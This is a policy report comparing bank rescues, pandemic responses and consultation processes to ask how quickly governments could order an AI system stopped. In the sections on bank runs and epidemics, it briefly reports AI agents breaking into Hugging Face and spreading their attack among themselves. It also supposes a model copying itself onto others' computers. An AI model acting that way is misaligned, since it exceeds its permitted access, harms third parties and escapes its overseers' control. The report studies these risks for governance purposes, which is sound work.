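Preparation also mattered. During the weekend, staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third bank regulator collected current withdrawal figures from the banks they supervised. The FDIC's lawyers circulated the documents before its board met. Meanwhile, Treasury staff talked to asset managers and venture capital firms and checked banks' public filings. Working simultaneously saved time, but the three bodies relied on much of the same evidence, so their unanimity is weaker support for the decision than three independent judgements would be.

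The FDIC had also repeatedly found weaknesses in how Signature managed its cash since 2018. A two-day decision procedure does not help much when officials have left a problem alone for five years.

GAO concludes that the guarantees probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week and then stabilised. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme on the same Sunday, and GAO could not separate the effects of the two measures. Banks had borrowed about $74 billion under that programme by 19 April, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023).

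The law adds several checks after the decision. The Treasury must notify congressional committees within three days, GAO must review every use of the exception, and other banks must repay any loss through a special levy. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the loss from the 2023 guarantees at $16.7 billion and notes that a recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision. None of these checks can cancel a guarantee once depositors have their money. They may make officials more careful the next time, which is weaker protection than a veto but does not delay the weekend decision.

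### Slovakia's veto over the euro rescue fund

In July 2011 euro-area leaders agreed to enlarge the fund they used to rescue indebted governments. All 17 countries had to ratify the change, and by October only Slovakia had not. Its government needed 76 votes in parliament. On 11 October, 55 of the 124 deputies present voted in favour, nine voted against and 60 abstained (DW, 2011), so the plan failed.

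Most Slovak deputies probably did not oppose the fund, although Freedom and Solidarity, a party in the governing coalition, did. The largest opposition party, Smer-SD, supported it but withheld its votes to break up the coalition and force an early election, according to *Slovakia*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The prime minister had tied the vote to the government's survival, hoping to get Freedom and Solidarity to vote for the fund, so the defeat also brought down the government. The next day the outgoing coalition offered an election in March 2012 in return for the opposition's support. Parliament approved the fund on 13 October, according to European Sources Online's *Slovakia votes against expanded EFSF* (2011).

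The rejection added only two days to the three months that ratification had already taken. But it shows how a unanimity rule can attract unrelated disputes. Smer-SD was in the position that Ganghof described, rejecting something it preferred to the status quo because it could get more by waiting. With 17 national parliaments involved, this could have happened in many places.

The euro area later changed the rule for emergencies. The European Stability Mechanism, a permanent rescue fund that opened in 2012, normally needs unanimous agreement to grant aid. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, 85% of the votes cast is enough. Each country's votes depend on its share of the fund's capital. Slovakia has about 1% and cannot block an emergency decision alone, but Germany, France and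 Italy can each do so because they each have more than 15%.

The emergency rule therefore removes most of the vetoes and keeps those of the three largest contributors, who would bear most of the losses. An international agreement on stopping AI systems could weight votes similarly. The country where the developer is based would probably keep a veto in practice, however few votes it had, because its police and courts would have to enforce any order to stop a system.

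### Politics after a crisis

A frightening event can make legislators agree to something they have just rejected, as it did in 2008, but the effect may not last. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) compared politics in up to 70 countries in the five years before and the five years after financial crises.

After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by about six percentage points, from an average of 56%, and the opposition's rose by about eight. This was true whether or not the party in power during the crisis stayed in office. Legislatures also split into more parties. In surveys of about 250,000 people in 60 countries, the share of voters who placed themselves in the political centre fell after three of the four types of crisis.

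Mian and colleagues suggest that a crisis sets creditors against debtors. A bank that could have forgiven a loan in good years may fail if it forgives the loan during a crisis, when the borrower most needs relief. If the two groups' preferences diverge, both will accept fewer of the same policies.

The evidence that this leads to gridlock is weaker, as they acknowledge. Financial regulation did change after crises, but usually not by much. Most changes scored well below 0.1 on a scale where adopting the first international agreement on bank capital would score about 0.33. Countries with weaker governments made fewer large reforms, though the results were too imprecise to rule out a bigger effect of crises in either direction.

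These findings seem to conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, who found more reforms in years when the economy shrank. Both could be right if a crisis makes agreement easier for some months and then harder for some years. If so, a legislature that waits for a serious AI incident before writing a permanent law might have only a short time to finish it. AI developers and the victims of an incident could also come to disagree more, as creditors and debtors do after a financial crisis, although there have been too few AI incidents to test that.

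### Who benefits from a fast rescue?

The main objection to fast rescues is that they help banks at everyone else's expense. *Resolving Debt Overhang*, an earlier version of the study by Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, found that American creditors used the political system more effectively than debtors in the recession of 2008–09 and protected themselves through bailouts. Quick procedures tend to favour those who already have contacts among officials, because a few large banks can organise over a weekend and millions of people with mortgages can't.

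*The political economy of financial crisis policy* cites research by Detragiache and Ho that governments which commit more public money often see slower recoveries, and treats this as a sign that expensive rescues do not speed recovery. But the worst crises also attract the largest rescues, so the spending may not have caused the slower recoveries.

Rescues also create moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will cover their losses. The 2023 guarantees did not save the shareholders or managers of the two banks, but large depositors elsewhere now have less reason to check whether their own bank is safe. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and act before they have shown a need. It suggests that other banks might have survived the 2023 withdrawals without help. Nobody can observe what would have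 happened without the guarantees, so officials who intervene too early rarely face evidence of their mistake.

Congress tried to limit these problems in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. During the financial crisis, officials had stretched the systemic risk exception to justify two programmes open to all banks, including healthy ones. The Act confined the exception to banks that have already failed. It also stopped the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending power to rescue a single firm, and required the Treasury Secretary's prior approval for any emergency programme. This extra veto does not seem to have caused much delay. The Federal Reserve responded forcefully to the COVID-19 pandemic, and in March 2023 its staff proposed the new lending programme and the Treasury approved it in one weekend.

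It is less clear that the limits worked. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that the guarantees for two failed banks, together with open-ended lending to all the others, amounted to a broad guarantee of deposits. Congress had made clear that it did not want the agencies to create such a guarantee without a joint resolution. If Skinner is right, officials avoided Congress's veto by combining two powers that did not need its consent.

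### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI incident resembles a bank run in some ways. Damage can spread while officials are still conferring, the company involved knows more than the government, and it is best to settle who decides before anything goes wrong. The table compares the two American bank rescues with the position an official would face if an AI system had to be stopped in December 2026.

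| What has to be settled | Bank rescue, 2008 | Bank guarantees, 2023 | Stopping an AI system in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | House, Senate and president | Two boards and the Treasury Secretary | No federal AI regulator exists |
| What justifies action | Congress debated it | A test written into law | No federal test exists |
| What the remedy is | Congress wrote it that week | Protection of uninsured deposits | It depends on the system and who runs it |
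| Who carries it out | The Treasury, with new powers | The FDIC, already in control of the banks | Mostly private companies |
| Who bears the cost | Taxpayers, at least at first | Other banks, through a levy | Unsettled |

Congress could fill in the first two rows of the last column with a single law. The third and fourth rows are harder to fill, and the comparison begins to fail there.

Bank regulators can insure deposits, lend against good assets, and sell or close a bank, and they have done each many times. Their examiners already have access to the banks' books and were in frequent contact with vulnerable banks throughout that weekend. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes control of it and can keep it running under new management. No public body could take over a frontier AI model on a Friday and operate it safely on Monday. Colgan and colleagues found that an American official who decided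 to stop an uncooperative operator's system might have no quick, lawful way to do so.

Finance also has a public lender. A bank run is a shortage of money, and the Federal Reserve can supply almost unlimited money, so the government can end a panic without much cooperation from the people who started it. No equivalent resource makes an AI system stop. More computing power or money might help the defenders, but an attack can continue until someone finds the machines and shuts them down.

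Much of the harm from a bank failure is also easier to repair than harm from an AI incident. In 2023 the government could protect depositors first and recover the $16.7 billion cost from other banks afterwards. If an AI system publishes stolen medical records, a levy on the industry can compensate the patients but can't make the records private again. Reviewing an order after the fact is therefore less useful for AI incidents, unless the order is a pause that officials can lift.

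In 2023, the weekend gave officials until Monday morning to act because markets and most bank branches were closed, though the Treasury learned that runs at other banks were continuing. AI agents can operate at any hour, and those that broke into Hugging Face arrived on a Saturday.

AI developers would also usually press officials in the opposite direction from banks. Banks want to be rescued, so a bank with influence over regulators pushes them to act too soon and too generously, whereas an AI developer will rarely want a stop order and so would use its influence to make them wait. The moral hazard is different too, because the prospect of a stop order gives a developer more reason to be careful, although it may also give the developer a reason to report incidents late.

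## What do pandemic responses show about vetoes and speed?

No central bank can end an epidemic or an AI incident by supplying money, as it can with a bank run. Officials have to find out where the problem is spreading and then stop people from doing things they are normally free to do. In early 2020 nearly every government had to do this within a few weeks, so researchers can compare well over a hundred countries that had different institutions but faced the same virus.

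Delaying the response to COVID-19 was unusually harmful. Hsiang, Hultgren and colleagues (2020) estimated in *The Effect of Large-Scale Anti-Contagion Policies on the COVID-19 Pandemic* that early infections grew by about 38% a day where governments did nothing. At that rate, infections double roughly every two days, so a parliament that debated a lockdown for a week would have faced almost ten times as many infections by the time it voted.

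### Did countries with more checks act later?

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted nationwide school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement and information campaigns. The study covered 15 January to 30 March 2020. Starting from each country's first reported case, it estimated the daily chance that a country without a given measure would adopt it. Each country in the same region that had already adopted the measure raised that chance by about 32%, and each additional point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy lowered it by about 6%.

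The 6% reduction compounds with each point, so a country ten points more democratic than another would have had about half the daily chance of acting (0.939¹⁰ ≈ 0.53). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 12% reduction per point to practically none. The effect came mainly from school and workplace closures.

The evidence of copying is stronger. Four of the measures reached about 80% of OECD countries within two weeks in March, although the epidemic was much further along in some countries than in others. A country's death rate poorly predicted when it acted. The virus also spread between neighbours, so some of them may have been responding to the same threat rather than copying each other.

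Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, also found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and that the most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow. They conclude that entrenched rights are difficult to encroach on. But they could not explain why reactions varied widely among democracies.

Some later research suggests the opposite. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025) compared 188 countries and found that democracies locked down faster. Cronert's *Democracy, State Capacity, and COVID-19 Related School Closures* found the same for school closures in 134 countries. In a later version covering up to 170 countries, a country about as democratic as Chile closed its schools 8 to 11 days sooner than one about as democratic as Turkey, other things being equal. Cronert's explanation is that politicians who can lose an election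 fear being blamed for deaths.

Differences between the samples probably explain some of the disagreement. Most OECD countries are democracies, so a comparison among them may reflect other differences, such as how competent their civil services are. Cronert found that countries with more effective governments closed their schools later. Measured speed also depends on when the count starts. A country that does little testing reports its first case late, so it looks quick if the count begins on that day. The gap between autocracies and democracies may also have been short-lived. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of this research, describes a study by Chiplunkar and Das in which autocracies had stricter containment rules before their first case, but democracies caught up within a week of theirs.

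These results don't isolate the effect of vetoes, because a democracy can have one veto player or six. Cronert tested vetoes more directly, using an index of political constraints, a measure of regional governments' power and whether the country had a presidential system. None of these had a statistically significant effect on when schools closed. This may be because closing schools seldom requires a new law, so the vetoes that slow legislation usually don't apply. Cronert chose school closures partly because most governments had wide discretion over their timing.

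Britain is an example of delay without vetoes. Its government had a large majority and could close schools without waiting for a new law, but on 12 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, citing scientific advice, said that they would stay open. He announced their closure six days later. His chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, later told MPs that he had been frightened of pushing for an earlier change in case he was wrong and made things worse. The scientists could only advise, but overruling them was so daunting that their advice worked rather like a veto. El Salvador's president, by contrast, announced school closures on 11 March, before the country had any confirmed cases. Singapore, which has few checks on its government and a very capable civil service, kept schools open until April because it still had less disruptive options.

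### Imposing a lockdown and lifting one

Vetoes seem to have mattered more once the first emergency had passed. *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies* compares responses to the first wave of COVID-19. It found that central governments met little opposition while imposing lockdowns, and that the ideology of the governing parties explained much of the variation. When governments began to lift restrictions, party differences stopped mattering and veto players had a strong influence.

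Tsebelis's theory offers a plausible explanation. In March, doing nothing looked so dangerous that almost everyone preferred some kind of lockdown. By May the lockdown was the status quo, and people disagreed about which parts to drop. The effect of a veto then depended on the default, because someone with a veto could prolong restrictions that continued until officials lifted them but end restrictions that lapsed unless parliament renewed them.

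Federalism adds another kind of veto, because regional governments may have to agree to a policy or carry it out. Some researchers have found that federal states reacted faster, and others that centralised states did. Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, examined 80 countries during 2020 and found that policy changed about as abruptly where regional governments were strong as where they were weak. In their main analysis, the number of parties in the legislature also made little difference.

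Shafi and Mallinson report a much larger difference in deaths, averaging 69.2 per thousand people in countries with strong regional governments and 4.5 in those with weak ones. These figures can't be right, because the one for the United States, 351 per thousand, would mean that more than a third of Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020. The figures for the United States, Brazil (195) and India (149) all match the countries' total reported deaths in thousands. Large countries have more deaths in total, and many of them are federations. The analysis adjusts for population density and age but not for population size, so it is poor evidence that federalism caused more deaths.

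| Study | Countries | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebhatu and colleagues | 36 OECD members | Adopting five nationwide measures | More democratic countries were slower |
| Cheibub and colleagues | Democracies and autocracies | Imposing closures, bans and lockdowns | Democracies were slower |
| Hallerberg and Wehner | 188 | Imposing lockdowns | Democracies were faster |
| Cronert | Up to 170 | Closing schools | Democracies were faster, and political constraints had no clear effect |
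| *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies* | 35 | Imposing and lifting lockdowns | Veto players mattered when governments lifted them |
| Shafi and Mallinson | 80 | Changing policy during 2020 | Strong regional governments made little difference to abruptness |

All of these studies are observational, and countries with many vetoes also differ from those with few in wealth, geography and much else.

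### Did acting sooner save lives?

Because governments can make bad decisions quickly, the case for speed depends on whether early measures worked, and on the whole they seem to have. *Managing Pandemics* (2023) used data on 178 countries from December 2019 to November 2020 to estimate that lockdowns saved about 3.6 million lives in developed countries within 100 days of starting. Governments tend to lock down when they expect infections to rise, which can make lockdowns look useless or even harmful, so the researchers tried to model that anticipation. The estimate still depends on how many people would have died without lockdowns, and many frightened people would have stayed at home anyway.

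*Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave* compares 50 countries and links early action to lower mortality in the short run. How early measures came in the spread of the disease may have mattered more than which measures a country chose. Of the 50 countries, 47 closed primary schools but only half imposed a national lockdown.

*Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023) compared lockdown rules with data on people's movements in more than 130 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but there was no evidence that they were better at reducing travel. Accountable democracies appear to have achieved larger reductions for a given level of strictness. However, research on deaths in the first 100 days in 106 countries, summarised by the academic publisher's blog Transforming Society, found that similar measures were less effective in democracies,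 possibly because democracies started them too late. Both findings could be true, since people may obey a lockdown that begins after the virus has already spread. Deaths are also a less reliable measure than travel because some governments hid them.

There is little direct evidence on whether countries with more checks made fewer mistakes. Researchers would have to count needless closures as well as late ones, but the effects of needlessly missing school may not show for years, whereas deaths appear in official statistics within weeks. Sebhatu and colleagues suspect that some countries acted too early because they were copying their neighbours, but they couldn't determine the best date for any country. Records of AI incidents also lack evidence on needless interventions.

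The evidence on trust is also limited. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* found that deaths were associated with government effectiveness and with people's trust in institutions and one another. State capacity seemed to matter more than accountability to citizens, although this could change as the pandemic went on. But these studies treat trust as something a country already had when the virus arrived, so they can't show whether a parliamentary vote or court review helped preserve it.

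### The alarm of January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which in 2020 was its highest level of alarm. The director-general must hear from an Emergency Committee of outside experts before deciding, but the committee has no veto. In July 2022 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

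The World Health Organization's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020, could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and met again the next day. Several members thought it was too early, partly because the rules allowed only a yes or a no. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not overrule the committee. A week later it supported a declaration, and he made it the same day.

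| Date (2020) | What WHO did | Cases in WHO's worldwide count |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Declared no emergency, after two days of divided advice | 581 |
| 30 January | Declared an international emergency | 7,818 |
| 11 March | Described the outbreak as a pandemic | 118,319 |

The count grew more than thirteenfold during the week's delay, though some of this was testing catching up with infections that had already happened.

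The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international inquiry led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, examined these decisions in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (May 2021). It concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It was harsher about the response to the declaration, calling February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments waited to see what would happen instead of acting forcefully.

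If WHO had ignored its emergency committee, it could have declared the emergency at most eight days earlier. After the declaration, about six weeks passed before most OECD countries adopted the main restrictions. A declaration lets WHO issue recommendations, but countries don't have to follow them. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had also acted earlier, and the evidence that they were copying their neighbours gives little reason to think they would have.

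The alarm did have some effect. The United States announced restrictions on travellers from China the next day, and other countries did the same, although WHO had advised against travel restrictions. Governments apparently used the alarm to justify measures that were popular at home and put off those that would disrupt their own citizens' lives. Many governments acted within days of WHO using the word "pandemic" in March, though the word had no legal force. By then, hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed. Sebhatu and colleagues' main results didn't change when they allowed for the 11 March announcement, so the announcement doesn't account for the influence of neighbours.

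Removing a veto over an alarm therefore seems to achieve little when nobody has a duty to act on the alarm. An alarm can still be useful, since a few governments took it seriously. But a reform that speeds up an alarm needs to specify what officials must do in the days after they hear it.

### What governments changed afterwards

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these alarms, in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely, or are likely to, and could overwhelm health systems. They also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

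The new alert level is above the old one, so experts who think it is too early to declare an emergency still have only a yes-or-no choice. The reform clarified the alert and who should receive it, but WHO's recommendations remain voluntary, and no one gained the power to make a government act.

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that is legally binding on the countries that join it, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It covers topics such as preparedness and access to vaccines, and it states that WHO cannot order countries to impose lockdowns. Countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed their first target date for the annex, May 2026.

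The dispute is over what drug companies must give, and when, in return for samples and genetic data from countries where a new disease appears. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the African countries in the talks insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits are "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing". Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a contract to share the benefits before they got access.

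Because the talks work by consensus, every bloc can hold up the annex. How much leverage this gives a bloc depends on whether others can manage without its cooperation, as it did for the French doctors who refused to negotiate fees. Cullinan describes a view that manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it.

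Negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex have been slow. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates spent a week in September on questions such as what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Some saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The talks continued in November without a final text, and the target is now the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

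A permanent system for sharing pathogens may well deserve two years of negotiation, especially since poorer countries had to wait for vaccines last time. But if a pandemic begins before the annex is ready, governments will have to improvise again. They could have brought the rest of the treaty into force and kept negotiating the annex, although poorer countries would then have lost much of their bargaining power.

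### Emergency powers and sidelined parliaments

Some governments imposed restrictions under ordinary health law, and others declared an emergency. In England, the health secretary put the first lockdown into law on 26 March 2020 under a 1984 public health act, not the Coronavirus Act passed that week. Citing urgency, he signed the regulations without asking Parliament first. The House of Commons approved them on 4 May, 39 days later, after ministers had already amended them.

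Ordinary law can therefore sideline a parliament as effectively as an emergency declaration. Some governments also used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. A count of formal emergencies misses these cases, so it is a poor measure of how many governments escaped their usual checks.

Even so, *COVID-19 and democracy* reports Lundgren and colleagues' finding that weak democracies with poor preparedness were considerably more likely to declare emergencies than dictatorships or robust democracies. A dictator may not need extra powers, and a well-prepared democracy may already have suitable ones in its health laws. If so, a government can reduce its need for emergency powers by putting narrower ones into law in advance.

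By May 2020 more than 100 countries had passed emergency legislation that gave the executive more power, according to figures cited by Sebhatu and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that the pandemic put democracy at medium or high risk of declining in 82 countries, though this estimate doesn't count actual abuses.

*Coronavirus and the (Wannabe) Dictators*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes the abuses. Many happened within about four weeks, when governments were first realising how serious the virus was. PRIO is willing to forgive some missteps and overreactions from that period, but finds that governments later increased their use of force instead of correcting their mistakes. Some passed emergency laws with few limits and no end date. The best known, Hungary's, let the government rule by decree from the end of March until parliament ended the arrangement in June.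 Parliament could revoke the decrees, but this was not much of a check because the governing party held two-thirds of the seats.

Governments with a recent record of violence against civilians tended to impose curfews and lockdowns earlier and keep them longer. Some quick responses may therefore have been aimed more at suppressing protest than the virus. These governments would score well in a study that measures only speed.

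### Where AI incidents differ from epidemics

AI incidents can also spread exponentially, sometimes much faster than an epidemic, as when OpenAI's agents copied one another's attack on Hugging Face within hours. But the attack could spread only among the agents OpenAI was running, and the company could shut them all down. A model that copied itself onto other people's computers would spread more like an epidemic, as long as it could find enough computing power.

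Officials responding to an AI incident would also have to act on weak evidence, as they do in a pandemic. When nobody is sure what works, governments may copy whoever moves first. This could help if one country's stop order persuades others to act, but it could also spread a mistake, because regulators who copy one another don't review the decision independently.

The biggest difference between pandemics and AI incidents is that nobody owns a virus, while a few companies own the most capable AI systems. A lockdown restricts millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and it works only if most comply. In an AI incident, a government can order a single company to stop, which affects that company and its customers but doesn't confine anyone to their home or close a school. A wrongful stop order will usually do less harm than a wrongful lockdown, so governments can subject stop orders to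 fewer vetoes.

A drawback of ownership is that it gives a developer more reason to dispute the evidence, because the developer profits from keeping a popular model running. Nobody profits in the same way from letting a virus circulate.

Once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, governments can't stop it by sending an order to a single owner. They would have to find the copies or protect the likely victims, which is closer to controlling an epidemic and would involve many more people's rights.

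The pandemic evidence is also on the wrong timescale for the fastest AI incidents. Researchers measured national responses in days, and even the quickest governments had time for a cabinet meeting. The results are more useful for temporary AI rules, which take weeks or months and must later be lifted.

The lesson about alarms applies more directly to AI. Even if a report under California's SB 53 arrived on time, the developer alone could still decide whether to stop the system.

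## What do inclusive processes add, and how much time do they take?

England's first lockdown took effect before Parliament had voted on it and without a public consultation. A government that needs AI rules quickly will be tempted to skip these steps too. Supporters of inclusive processes claim that they give officials better information, improve companies' compliance, and produce rules that the public accepts as legitimate. How much a government would lose by skipping them depends on whether those claims are true.

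### What outsiders know

Environmental policy provides some of the best evidence that officials learn from outsiders. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2002) reviewed 239 published case studies of decisions in which companies, campaigners or residents took part. In most of them, the participants contributed new information or ideas, and the decision improved on the status quo. More intensive processes tended to produce better decisions. But researchers may prefer to write about processes that worked, and nobody knows what the officials would have decided alone.

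Officials don't learn equally from everyone. American agencies usually publish a draft rule and must consider public comments before they finish it. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes agencies made. Agencies appeared to alter rules to suit business commenters but not anyone else. Some of this may be useful, since companies often know best how a rule would work. It could also reflect capture, and the comments alone aren't enough to tell which.

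Millions of public comments can contain almost no information. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. Fake comments on an AI rule today would probably be better written.

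### Whether companies comply

*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019) reports a field experiment in Vietnam in which randomly chosen companies could comment on a draft rule about hazardous chemicals. These companies later viewed the government's authority to regulate more favorably, were more willing to let auditors into their factories, and complied better than companies in the control group.

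*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. Groups voted on whether to fine players who refused to cooperate, and a computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or override it. The same fine produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. These findings may not carry over to AI developers, because a factory that has to store its chemicals properly gives up much less than a developer that has to withdraw its most profitable model.

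Negotiating a rule has a weaker record than commenting on one. From the 1980s, some American agencies let affected groups negotiate a draft by consensus, hoping to save time and avoid lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its ordinary ones. Opponents challenged half of the negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for comparable rules. In *Assessing the Assessors*, Harter (2000), an early advocate of the method, disputed both Coglianese's timing figures and his treatment of lawsuits. *Regulatory Negotiation Versus Conventional Rule Making* (Langbein and Kerwin, 2000) drew on interviews with participants in both kinds of rulemaking and found that the negotiators were more satisfied and felt they had learned more.

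### Whether people accept the result

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages chose their development projects by a vote of all villagers, and others chose them at a meeting of representatives. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but people in the villages that voted were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute. Participation therefore seems to make people more content with a decision even when it hardly changes the decision.

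Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended mainly on whether it went in their favour, and that a fair procedure helped less than earlier research had suggested. So a developer will probably still resent an order to shut down its model, even after a full hearing.

All of this evidence concerns rules and projects that people had time to discuss. It supports consultation on temporary rules and permanent laws, but there is no comparable experiment on stop orders. An official with six hours to act can still call an engineer who knows the system and get some of the information that a public process would provide.

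### Consultation in the EU AI Act

Consultation itself rarely takes long. American comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) found little sign that procedural requirements generally slowed federal rules. However, officials may never start on a rule they expect to be exhausting, and such a rule would not appear in the data.

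The EU's AI Act took much longer, but public consultation took up little of that time. Before proposing the law, the European Commission invited comments on its plans from 19 February to 14 June 2020, a little under four months, and received 1,215 contributions.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 6 December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | 1 year 7 months |
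| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 2 years 1 month |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 2 years 7 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 6 years 7 months |
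| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 7 years 3 months |

National governments needed 19 months to agree among themselves. ChatGPT appeared six days before they finished, and the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so the negotiators then had a harder problem. Politics added to the difficulty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recounts that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for these models because they worried about competitiveness. Much of the time after August 2024 was a grace period that legislators gave companies to prepare.

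### A code with a thousand participants

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them. About 1,000 people took part, from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 and went through three public drafts. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late.

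Nine months is fairly quick for a document with so many contributors. Independent experts drafted the text, and participants could comment on it but not block it, so another hundred participants would have given the experts more comments to read without adding any veto points.

Inclusion explains part of the delay. The Commission said it had received requests to extend the consultation. But companies and the US government were also pressing for a weaker code, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the model providers had privileged access to the drafters. People outside the process cannot tell how much of the 69-day delay came from inclusion and how much from this pressure.

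The developers had leverage that the other participants lacked, because the code was voluntary and needed their signatures. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so taking part in the process evidently didn't guarantee compliance. The delay did little harm, since the legal duties still began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

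### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The delay to the high-risk rules was much longer. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August.

Standards committees work slowly because they need consensus among national delegations. These committees also had an unusually difficult subject, since nobody had an established test for whether a hiring system is accurate and fair enough. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. They also decided that standards with enough support at an earlier stage could be published without the usual final vote, which removed a veto point for those standards.

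In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. It cited the missing standards and countries that had not yet appointed their regulators. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the first set of duties from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the second from August 2027 to August 2028.

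The consensus procedure and the difficulty of the subject made the standards late, which made the postponement easier to justify. But the postponement was a political decision, since legislators could have kept the original dates and let companies show compliance in other ways. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

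The amendment took about eight months to pass, whereas the Act had taken 39. Parliament and the national governments had the same power to block both. The amendment was simpler, and if it had not passed by the old deadline of 2 August, the high-risk duties would have come into force without the standards. It took effect six days before that deadline.

### Thirteen years under a consensus rule

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention decides by consensus, so each of its 128 members can veto an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In November 2013, the members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting an international instrument, which may or may not be legally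 binding.

Seven countries had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the week.

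| When | What the draft offered |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiation of a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiation of a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiation of an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions |
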